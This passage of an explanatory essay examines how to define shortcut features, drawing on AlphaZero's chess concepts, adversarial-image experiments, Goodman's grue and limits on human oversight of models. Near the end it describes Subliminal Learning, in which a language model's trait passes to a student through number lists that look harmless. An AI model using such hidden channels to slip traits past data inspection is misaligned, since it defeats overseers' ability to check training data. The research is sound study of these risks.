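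$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t\le T ,$$

where $T$ is the length of the line and $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of $v$'s entries. Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero, so that the concept depends on only a few of the network's numbers. For example, if the 40th number is higher at every step of the chosen line, a $v$ that picks out only that number will do. (As written, a $v$ made up entirely of zeros would also do, so in practice the calculation has to exclude it.) If the plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is the other way round. The researchers also add worse lines that branch off a move or two later, which leaves fewer directions that fit by accident.

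Many directions would still fit by accident, because each layer that Schut and colleagues searched outputs 16,384 numbers, which makes a few dozen conditions easy to satisfy. A direction is more interesting if it also separates good lines from bad ones in other positions. They call such positions prototypes of the concept and use them as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

The researchers searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. The disagreements should therefore involve things that AlphaZero learned late in its training.

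### Two filters

The researchers first tested whether a concept was teachable by trying to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. They trained this student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

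The students that trained on a concept's puzzles improved much more than the controls. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. They also improved more than the controls on random positions, so they seem to have learned some general chess along with the concept.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. A novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

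For the novelty filter, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. From each collection they computed a set of basic directions, $u_i^{\text{AZ}}$ and $u_i^{\text{human}}$, that together account for the layer's outputs. They then tried to rebuild the concept from the first $k$ directions of each set and compared the errors:

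$$\text{novelty}=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2 .$$

A positive score means directions from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ the researchers tried.

This test is objective, but it measures whether positions from human games produce similar numbers in AlphaZero's network, which isn't quite the same as whether people know a concept. A grandmaster can understand an idea that seldom comes up in grandmaster games. The candidate concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably favours AlphaZero's directions. Even so, the test excluded more than a quarter of the concepts.

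Schut and colleagues say that many of their raw candidate concepts were already known or fitted only a single position, and it makes sense to discard those. But the teachability filter would also discard a real concept that a network cannot learn from a small set of examples. The grandmasters never saw any of the discarded concepts, so we cannot infer from their results how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

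### A bishop that takes a detour

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero's solution puts the bishop on g5, further along the same diagonal. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop goes back to e3.

The bishop is now where the grandmaster wanted it, but Black's pawn has moved to h6, which weakens the position around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This is normally a bad exchange, but here White comes out better, whereas White would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square.

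Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are old ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues suggest that the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas and when it applies them, though they accept that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. One player described an idea from another puzzle for this concept as useful but "not natural".

### The grandmasters' scores

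Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The paper reports their scores anonymously.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, different ones for each player. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best continuations. In the third, they tried to solve four new puzzles per concept. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases, and never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

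| Player | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16. All four players improved, but nearly half of the overall gain comes from the first player, who had solved nothing before and so could not have done worse.

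Schut and colleagues also report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (an estimate of how far chance might have shifted the average) of 0.12. That error looks too small. The players did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two, and any set of whole-number changes that fits these counts and this average has a standard error of at least about 0.32. A cruder check uses only the direction of each change. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would show an improvement about one time in 18. So the scores probably rose for some reason other than luck, but the evidence isn't strong. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

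### Did the players learn the concepts?

Scores may also have risen because the new puzzles were easier. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, random division does not guarantee that the phases were equally difficult. According to the preprint, some puzzles were also uninformative.

Practice is a more serious alternative explanation. By the third phase, the players had seen a dozen or more solutions in which the natural move was wrong. They could have learned to distrust natural moves in this test without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players look for non-obvious moves anyway and are probably harder to influence. That is plausible, but a player who knows that every position contains an unusual plan is still in a different situation from one playing an ordinary game.

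A control group would help separate the two explanations. The student networks had random positions as a control, but the grandmasters had none. Some players could study AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles for other, equally strange concepts before taking the same final test. If they improved just as much, the specific concepts would not be responsible for the improvement. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) makes a related comparison between people who study a machine's explanations and people who study only examples. It reports that explanations generated by language models were not yet enough to teach people the strategy it tested.

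The Lichess post questions whether the players lacked concepts. It suggests that people often recognize a familiar idea in a position but reject the move because they miss something critical several moves later. In the bishop puzzle, a grandmaster could easily think of provoking the pawn and still fail to see the queen sacrifice that justifies it. AlphaZero's advantage would then be better calculation rather than additional concepts.

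This explains well why the players missed moves at the start. It explains their improvement less well, because studying a dozen solutions is unlikely to make a grandmaster calculate better. But the solutions may have changed which moves the players chose to calculate. If they calculated more unusual moves of every kind, the practice effect again explains the improvement. If they looked for the kind of plan shown in the solutions, they had learned something close to a concept, even if they couldn't name it.

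A test that doesn't depend on finding the best move would be more direct. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests having a model teach people a machine's concept through examples and quizzes, then asking them to predict whether the concept is present in new positions. A player could pass this test without calculating the whole line, and distrusting natural moves in general would not help much if the test included unusual plans from other concepts.

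### How far people's limits can move

If the players did learn these concepts, they could not grasp them only until someone collected suitable examples. A verdict based on whether people can perceive the concepts would then change, as it did for sex differences in the retina.

The study gives little reason to think that people can learn everything in AlphaZero. The four grandmasters are among the best players in the world, and the concepts were selected for being easy to teach to a network, but after the teaching the players still missed more than half of the puzzles. More time might help, and Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. Weaker players might need a different kind of teaching.

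*Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few studies have used the knowledge in superhuman chess programs to teach people, and it aims to select puzzles that help players learn. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) continues the AlphaZero research by examining the internal workings of a strong chess network.

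### What winning can check

People can test whether AlphaZero's concepts work without understanding them. Because AlphaZero trained only against itself, it could have learned plans that succeed only against an opponent with the same weaknesses. Such plans would be shortcuts under the shift-based definition if the designers wanted a program that beats all opponents. The match against Stockfish tested this, and Silver and colleagues also had the two programs play 100 games from each of 12 popular human openings. AlphaZero won convincingly from every opening.

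Those results concern AlphaZero's play as a whole, which could be strong even if one of its concepts were bad. To check one concept, researchers could have several strong programs play on from its puzzle positions, half the time after AlphaZero's move and half after the natural one. If AlphaZero's move led to better results against varied opponents, the concept would be legitimate signal under the shift-based definition, even if no grandmaster ever learned it.

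This works because the rules of chess determine who wins, the result is known at the end of each game, and researchers can replay the same position as often as they like. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice to compare two decisions, and may wait years to learn how one turned out. A strange plan that keeps winning within the rules is good chess, but in other tasks the score only approximates what people want, so a high score can come from exploiting the difference. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the same optimisation process produces both real breakthroughs and pathological exploits.

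The grandmaster study treated AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers, which is credible given AlphaZero's record, but it did not measure whether the players later won more games. Scientists who learned a concept from a machine would need another way to check their new solutions, such as an experiment whose result doesn't depend on the machine. Experimental results can be noisy, but the physical world is not trying to deceive the scientist, as King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*.

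## Whether to define a shortcut by the intended shift or by human perception

The table shows whether each earlier case counts as a shortcut under each definition. For the perception-based definition, it uses the narrower version, in which a shortcut is a predictive feature that people could not use.

| Feature | What makes an answer right | Shift-based verdict | Perception-based verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
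| Grass under a cow | What people see in the picture | Shortcut if cows may stand anywhere | Not a shortcut, though people would not rely on grass alone |
| Non-robust features in CIFAR-10 | What people see in the picture | Shortcut if the model must withstand an adversary; otherwise unsettled | Shortcut, unless people could learn to see them |
| Planted noise mask | What people see in the picture | Shortcut | Shortcut |
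| Colour fringes from a lens | Where the patch came from | Shortcut only if a change of task counts as a shift | Shortcut, unless people may magnify the picture |
| Compression and camera traces | What people see in the picture | Shortcut where the traces stop going along with the classes | Shortcut |
| The 5% of pixels a network chose | What people see in the picture | Unsettled | Shortcut, at least for people without practice |
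| Sex in retinal photographs | The patient's record | Mostly not a shortcut, despite some loss of accuracy on a new source | Shortcut, except for the differences people have learned |
| Signs of a weak heart in an electrocardiogram | An ultrasound scan | Probably not a shortcut | Shortcut, except for signs that cardiologists recognise |
| Race, in a network that diagnoses disease | Whether the patient has the disease | Shortcut where the link between race and disease changes | Shortcut |
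| Clues to diet in knee X-rays | What the patient eats | Shortcut at clinics whose patients eat differently | Shortcut |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | The rules of chess | No sign of a shortcut | Shortcut until players learn them |

The last column is nearly uniform because people miss the feature in every row except the one about grass. The planted mask and the signs of a weak heart get much the same verdict, although the mask is noise that researchers added and the heart signal helped doctors make diagnoses. This is a serious weakness if the word "shortcut" is meant to help someone decide which imperceptible features to rely on. The shift-based verdicts vary more, but most are conditional, and nobody can apply them without first deciding where the model has to work.

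### How researchers use the word

For their survey, Bell and Wang searched an academic database for papers about spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts. After discarding irrelevant and low-quality papers, they had 287 left, and they recorded the reason given in each for objecting to the correlations it discusses.

| Reason for objecting to a correlation | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
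| It does not generalise | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It does harm | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper can give several reasons. Researchers appeal to generalisation more than twice as often as to human-likeness, so the shift-based definition is closer to common usage. The 44% somewhat overstates its lead because Bell and Wang include papers that object only to features that fail on held-out data, which is ordinary overfitting. The features in dispute here pass i.i.d. tests.

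As with race in X-rays, harm can be a reason to object to a feature even if its link to the answer is stable. Bell and Wang give the example of programs that detect abusive posts. Minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so a mention of such a group does predict abuse. But a program that relies on this link will also flag harmless posts in which people mention their own identity.

### Stating the shift-based definition exactly

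Let $\mathcal{D}_0$ be the training distribution and $\mathcal{S}$ a set of distributions that the designers name, such as X-rays from any hospital in the country. With the measure of usefulness from the adversarial experiments, a feature $f$ is a shortcut if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_0}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho \qquad\text{but}\qquad \min_{\mathcal{D}\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ <\ \rho ,$$

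where $\rho$ is the lowest usefulness the designers will accept. The feature predicts well enough in training, but there is at least one named condition in which it doesn't.

Two papers from 2026 offer formal definitions that differ from this one and from each other. The formula quoted earlier from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* compares training with a single deployment distribution and defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the answer only in training. The paper also describes a test in which the set of shifts is not a matter of opinion.

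Its models predict which of several optimisation algorithms will do best on a problem. An optimisation algorithm looks for the input that gives a function its lowest value. Some algorithms only check which of two values is lower, not by how much, so they behave exactly as before if someone stretches the values unevenly but keeps them in the same order. The right prediction therefore stays the same, and a model whose predictions get worse must have relied on something that the algorithms ignore. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, a model with all the usual features scored 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot change scored 0.45 on both.

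In this case, mathematics determines which shifts a model should withstand. For algorithms that use the values themselves, the same stretching can change which algorithm does best, so a lower score would not by itself show that the model relies on a shortcut. Researchers seldom have such a theorem for photographs or X-rays.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* instead defines a shortcut by comparing two features in a particular model. Its example uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model has to separate low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), and in training, colour usually goes along with the answer. To compare colour with digit, we take two sets of pairs of pictures. Pairs in $\Omega_{\text{colour}}$ differ in colour but not in digit group, such as a red 3 and a green 3. Pairs in $\Omega_{\text{digit}}$ differ in digit group but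 not in colour, such as a red 3 and a red 7. For pairs from each set $\Omega_k$, we then calculate

$$S_k=\Pr(\text{the model's two answers agree})-\Pr(\text{the two right answers agree}).$$

Colour is a shortcut relative to digit if $S_{\text{colour}}<S_{\text{digit}}$, and half the difference between the two measures the bias.

A model that uses only colour gives the red 3 and the green 3 different answers, although the right answer is the same, so $S_{\text{colour}}=0-1=-1$. It gives the red 3 and the red 7 the same answer, although the right answers differ, so $S_{\text{digit}}=1-0=1$. The bias is 1, the highest possible value. For a model that always classifies the digit correctly, both quantities are 0 and so is the bias.

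The formula contains an implicit distribution shift, even though no second distribution appears in it. In each of these pairs, one picture has the colour that usually goes with the other digit group. Such pictures are uncommon in training, and applying the definition amounts to testing the model on them.

This definition covers a case the other one misses, where a model relies on a large, unreliable number even though a perfect feature is available. But it is very broad. The paper proves that if some core feature always matches the right answer, then any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut. This follows if the model's own answer counts as a feature, which the paper's definition seems to allow. Compared with the core feature, the model's answer has a bias of 1 as long as the model gives both answers and makes some mistakes. A model that fails only on a few badly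 blurred digits would then have a shortcut, which is not how people normally use the word. A definition based on a named set of distributions avoids this, because a mistake counts only if the feature behind it becomes less reliable when conditions change.

### Someone has to choose the shifts

No feature stays predictive under every possible shift. Even the shape of a cow stops predicting "cow" in a collection of photographs of cow statues. Bell and Wang point out that every correlation would be spurious if it had to hold under every distribution, because none does. They also find that researchers rarely say which distributions they have in mind. Photographs from another city and photographs from another continent could both count as a "natural" shift, and a feature may stay predictive under only one of them.

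The definition therefore depends on the choice of intended shift, but people can state that choice and argue about it openly, just as engineers state the load a bridge has to carry. If two people disagree about whether fine detail in a cow's coat is a shortcut, they can work out whether they disagree about the detail itself or about which cameras the classifier has to work with.

A developer could abuse this freedom by naming only easy shifts. A hospital that lists only its own machines will find few shortcuts, and its network may still fail when the hospital replaces a machine. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that people with different interests, including users and developers, should define the tests.

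Imperceptible features make the choice harder even for honest designers. They can guess that a classifier trained on cows in fields might fail to recognize a cow on a beach, but if they cannot see the pattern a network uses, they may not know which changes would break it.

Even when the designers know which shift breaks a feature, they may reasonably decide to use it. Suppose an invisible feature gives the right answer 95% of the time in normal conditions but only 5% of the time after its link to the label reverses. A visible feature gives the right answer 80% of the time in both conditions. If a share $q$ of the cases are reversed, the accuracy of the invisible feature is

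$$0.95\,(1-q)+0.05\,q=0.95-0.9\,q .$$

This is more than 0.80 only if $q$ is less than 1/6. The invisible feature is right 90.5% of the time when 5% of cases are reversed, and 68% of the time when 30% are reversed.

Under the formal definition, the invisible feature is a shortcut as soon as the named set includes the reversed condition, however rare that condition is. Designers who care only about average accuracy should still prefer the invisible feature when reversals are rare enough. But average accuracy doesn't show where the mistakes fall. If all the reversed cases come from one hospital in ten, and the hospitals are the same size, the invisible feature is right 86% of the time overall and beats the visible one, but 95% of patients at that hospital get the wrong answer. If an adversary can reverse any case at will, $q$ is 1 and the feature's accuracy under normal conditions is no help.

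### Who sets the label

The best argument for the perception-based definition is that human judgement determines which label is correct. In CIFAR-10, "cat" is the right label for a picture because people see a cat in it. If so, a change people cannot perceive cannot make "dog" the right label, and a model that switches to "dog" after such a change has made a mistake. Features that such changes can reverse may correlate with the label, but they cannot be what makes it correct.

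Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, rely on part of this argument. They count a network's answer to a perturbed picture as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the original, and they assume small perturbations do not change the true class. They also note that some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, have an answer that doesn't depend on people. In those tasks, we want a model to give the correct answer even if people would give a different one.

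The same reasoning applies to medicine. If a biopsy or the patient's later health determines the label, two scans can look identical to every radiologist even though only one of the patients has cancer. The imperceptible difference between the scans may then be what a network should detect, and the argument for defining shortcuts by human perception no longer holds. It also fails for detecting sex from retinal photographs, detecting weak hearts from electrocardiograms, and AlphaZero's chess. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the aim is not always to match the human decision rule, since in medicine we may want a system that does better than people.

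If the training labels come from radiologists reading the same scans, a network that detects something they missed will get a lower score for it, even if a biopsy would confirm the finding.

Even where people's judgement fixes the label, an imperceptible change can alter it when a picture is close to the border between two classes. A long series of changes, each too small to notice, can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so at some point most people's answer has to change. For clear pictures, imperceptible features do not determine the label, but they can still be good evidence for it. For example, fine detail in the coat does not make an animal a cow, but a classifier can safely use that detail if every camera in use records it.

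Defining a shortcut by human perception also requires deciding whose perception counts. Bell and Wang note that research on human vision draws mostly on people from Western, educated and rich societies, and that some key findings were quite different elsewhere.

### How people respond to adversarial images

Experiments on adversarial images suggest that there is no sharp line between what people can and cannot perceive. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had perturbed some pictures towards the wrong class by up to 32 levels out of 255 per pixel, using ten networks together and a filter that imitates the blur of the eye. People could notice a change of this size on the screen, but with unlimited time they generally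 still chose the right class.

A perturbation might cause mistakes just by making a picture messier, so Elsayed and colleagues used two controls. In one, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but removed its fit with the picture. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the upside-down controls. In the other control, neither available answer was correct, as when participants saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the class that the perturbation favoured more often than chance, which suggests that it did more than make the picture messier.

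*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same brief-viewing experiment and puts the rise in errors over the upside-down control at 4 to 9 percentage points. Further experiments used much smaller perturbations and let people look for as long as they liked. A participant might see two nearly identical pictures of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Someone who always picked the more distorted picture would choose the same one for both questions, so that habit cannot explain a tendency to pick the picture that fits the question.

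Across perturbations of 2 to 16 levels, the 389 participants in this experiment followed the perturbation about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At 2 levels they followed it in 52% of trials, compared with 50% by guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations followed them 85.3% of the time.

So people do respond to these patterns, but very weakly. Someone who relied on a signal that is right 52% of the time would do little better than chance. But if 1,000 people each had a 52% chance of being right, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. It is unclear whether such a pattern should count as one people can perceive, so the perception-based definition needs a rule for how far above chance people must score, how long they may look and whether they may practise or pool their answers.

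People's weak response to the perturbations does little to undermine the argument about labels. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people directly what a single perturbed picture showed, few answered wrongly, even with perturbations of 16 levels. People's considered answers can still determine the label, although their guesses lean slightly the other way.

The experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* used stronger patterns. In the first, 200 people looked at 48 strange images that a network had confidently labelled as objects. For each image they chose between the network's label and a random one from the set, and picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When another group saw all 48 labels at once, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

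*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) uses the same data to show that the 88% is easy to misread. With 48 labels, a participant who matched the network on just two of 48 images counted as above chance. On average, people matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing. For the images that look like television static, the average was 29%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

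Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test with ten of the images. One contained a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano". They offered people "volcano" together with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also fit the curve. With sets of labels like this, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, just above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time, apparently because they could use colour or rough shape to rule out unlikely labels. The network was more than 99% confident even with every rival label available. These results make it hard to claim that people can recognise what the network recognises, though people do pick up some of the same clues.

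### Green, grue and the features people find natural

If human perception has such blurred limits, we need a further reason to use it as a standard for which features to trust. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) connects this problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

Goodman invented the word "grue". An emerald is grue if, say, it is green before 2040 or blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two claims imply different colours from 2040 on. Everyone expects emeralds to stay green, but it is hard to say why the evidence favours that.

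In machine learning terms, green and grue are features that do equally well on any i.i.d. test with examples from before 2040. Only a shift to later examples distinguishes them, just as moving the shapes distinguished location from shape in the pictures of stars and moons.

Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject it, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. If "bleen" means blue before 2040 or green after it, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as "grue before 2040 and bleen after it". For that person, green is the feature whose definition mentions a date. Goodman concluded that we prefer green only because it is entrenched, which means that people have long used it to make predictions. That preference could be a historical accident.

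The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that evolution gives us a better reason to prefer green to grue. Human senses respond to certain features because tracking them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so green has a long record of success that grue lacks. This is perhaps the best philosophical support for the perception-based definition. Features that people find natural have been useful for millions of years in changing conditions, whereas a pattern that only a network detects may have been shown to work only on an i.i.d. test set from one collection of pictures.

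Buckner sets out the limits of Quine's answer. It gives us some reason to trust the features we find natural, but no reason to think that other features are unreliable. Quine expected mature sciences to gradually discard our inborn sense of similarity and keep whatever features make theories successful. Our ancestors' survival also never depended on reading X-rays, so we can infer little from evolution about which patterns in them are reliable.

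Other animals show how narrow human perception can be. Buckner points out that many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell in the eye, whereas most people have three. Some birds can see markings on a mate whose feathers look plain to us. Those markings are real, and a biologist who dismissed them because people can't see them would fail to understand how the birds choose mates.

### Artefacts

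Buckner argues that some non-robust features may be artefacts of the network's own processing, much as colour fringes in a photograph are artefacts of the camera lens. People in the debate over adversarial examples tend to treat these features as either real patterns in the data or meaningless noise. Artefacts can predict things reliably, but people who do not know where they come from can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

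Buckner's example is the Doppler effect. A train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it moves away, so a naive listener might conclude that the horn itself changes. Someone who knows the cause can use the change to measure speed. If sound travels at speed $c$, and the listener beside the track hears frequencies $f_1$ before the train passes and $f_2$ after it, the train's speed is

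$$v=c\,\frac{f_1-f_2}{f_1+f_2}.$$

For a horn that drops from 439 to 368 vibrations per second, with sound travelling at 340 metres per second, this gives a speed of about 30 metres per second. Weather forecasters use Doppler shifts in a similar way.

He draws another example from Fourier analysis, which rebuilds a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal. In an electrocardiogram, it could help a program time heartbeats, but it could cause a serious error if someone used the same analysis to measure voltage and set a pacemaker.

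### Whether knowing the origin is enough

The Fourier example suggests that researchers could not settle the argument about shifts and perception by finding out where each feature comes from and rejecting the artefacts. The overshoot has the same origin in both uses, but it helps with one and harms the other. Buckner accepts that, if "artefact" means an undesirable pattern, the same feature can be an artefact for one purpose and not for another.

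A feature with a natural origin is not necessarily safe either. Grass under a cow is a real part of the scene, not an instrument artifact, but it still misleads a classifier when the cow is on a beach. Origin therefore cannot replace the shift-based definition. It also cannot replace the perception-based one, because people may know exactly where a pattern comes from and still be unable to see it, as with the planted noise mask.

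Knowing the origin of a feature that nobody can see helps researchers name shifts to test. If they know that a lens causes the fringes, they can test the network on photographs from other lenses. Without some idea of the cause, they can only try whatever new hospitals and cameras they have and hope that one differs in the relevant way.

When the origin is unknown, Buckner suggests triangulation, which sociologists use when they can't fully trust any single method. Researchers would train many different kinds of network on the same data, and a feature that appeared in all of them would less likely be an artefact of one design. Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods comes close to this. Buckner adds that researchers do not yet know which design choices produce which features, so they do not know what to vary.

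Triangulation also cannot expose an artefact that was already in the data. If every photograph in a collection was taken through the same kind of lens, networks of every design may learn the fringes that lens produces. To detect this, researchers have to vary the cameras as well as the networks, which again means testing under a shift.

Finding the cause of a shortcut can also make it safe to use. The invisible feature in the example is right 95% of the time in one condition and wrong 95% of the time in the other. If designers discovered the cause and could detect which condition they were in, they could flip the model's answer in the reversed cases. The answers would then be right 95% of the time in both conditions, and the designers would never have to see the feature.

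## What imperceptible features mean for human oversight

The people who supervise a model in daily use usually know less than its designers about the features it relies on. They inspect its training data, check individual answers and read explanations of those answers. Sometimes they must approve the grounds for a decision as well as the decision. Imperceptible features interfere with each of these tasks differently.

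| Task | What the overseer needs | If nobody can perceive the deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the training data | To notice wrong labels and suspicious patterns | Reading the data misses the pattern, though statistical tests may find it |
| Check a single answer | A way to tell right answers from wrong ones | Works with a separate source for the answer, but not by looking at the same input again |
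| Read an explanation | A description that matches what the model computes | The description may name a visible feature that matters less |
| Approve the grounds | To know which feature decided the answer, and whether its use is acceptable | Impossible until someone identifies the feature |

Looking at the same input again is a limited check on a network's answer. If a doctor reviews a network's yes-or-no answers by looking at the same images and replaces every answer they disagree with, the final answers are all the doctor's own, and if they replace none, the final answers are all the network's. The two together can do better than either alone only if the doctor can tell which disagreements are the network's mistakes. Ophthalmologists who cannot see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph would turn a good network's answers into guesses if they corrected every one they disagreed with. When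 an electrocardiogram network flags a patient, an ultrasound scan is a much better check because it measures the heart in another way.

A model's answer can be correct without its grounds being acceptable. Someone may object to a diagnostic network using a hidden signal of a patient's race even when the diagnosis is right, but only if they know the network uses it.

### Explanations that are faithful and meaningful

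Ilyas and colleagues argue that non-robust features limit how well a network can be explained to people. Some explanation tools favour results that look natural to people, such as heat maps with smooth, compact regions. If a network relies on patterns that look like noise, these tools hide part of what it uses. They conclude that producing explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model "cannot be pursued independently from the training of the models themselves".

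If a network relies on features people cannot see, no tool can faithfully explain it after training by pointing only to things they can see. This kind of explanation may be possible for a network that has learned to use only visible features.

An unfaithful explanation can also be hard to detect. Suppose a network computes its score as $s=0.6\,r+0.8\,n$, where $r$ is a visible feature and $n$ an invisible one. Both have a variance of one, and in ordinary pictures their correlation is 0.9. An explanation that mentions only $r$ can then account for

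$$\frac{(0.6+0.8\times0.9)^2}{0.6^2+0.8^2+2\times0.6\times0.8\times0.9}\approx0.93$$

of the variation in the score. It would predict the network's behaviour well on ordinary pictures, although the network gives more weight to $n$. If someone reverses $n$ with a small perturbation, the score changes sharply and the explanation predicts no change at all. An explanation can therefore pass an i.i.d. test and fail under a shift, just as a classifier can.

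Ilyas and colleagues' argument is strongest if "meaningful" means that people can see the feature in the picture. But people can also understand a measurement of something they cannot see. With the planted noise mask, for example, the network measures how closely a picture's pixels match the mask. That explanation is complete, faithful and easy to follow, even though nobody looking at a masked frog would notice the mask. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner describes the features behind adversarial examples as "predictively useful, though inscrutable to humans", but a feature may be inscrutable only until someone finds the right measurement.

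However, someone has to find that measurement, and it may explain only part of what the network does. For example, the measured differences between men's and women's retinas explain little of the best networks' success at telling them apart. Other features may have no short description. A list of 10,000 weak clues with their weights could describe such a feature exactly, but an overseer could not use it to judge a case.

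Imperceptible features are also a reason not to rely mainly on human intuition to understand networks. People who look inside a network for familiar concepts will tend to overlook the unfamiliar ones, so their account could keep improving but never be complete. A full explanation might still be possible, but perhaps not in terms that people find intuitive. This is a reason to put more effort into building networks that are robust and interpretable from the start, especially since adversarially trained networks tend to have internal features that are easier for people to visualise and describe. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, so the argument is weaker for other kinds of model.

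How much this matters depends on why a network is vulnerable. If it has become sensitive to a signal that does not help it classify, developers can train the sensitivity away without losing accuracy. But if the signal is useful, removing the sensitivity makes the network less accurate, so developers have a reason to keep it even though overseers cannot check it. The permuted set suggests that many non-robust features are useful. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* adds that adversarial examples matter even for systems that nobody will attack, because they imply that people poorly understand the systems they build.

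### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

The random-label pictures that Ilyas and colleagues made look mislabelled, so an inspector would probably have thrown them out, even though they could teach a network something true. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues studied language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. They found that, conversely, training data can look harmless and still pass on an unwanted trait.

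*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune, or further train, a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when the researchers ask for its favourite animal, in some cases it names a cat much more often than before.

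The student is trained to predict the teacher's next number. The hidden patterns help it do this, so they are predictive features that people cannot recognise. The preference for cats is a side effect of learning them.

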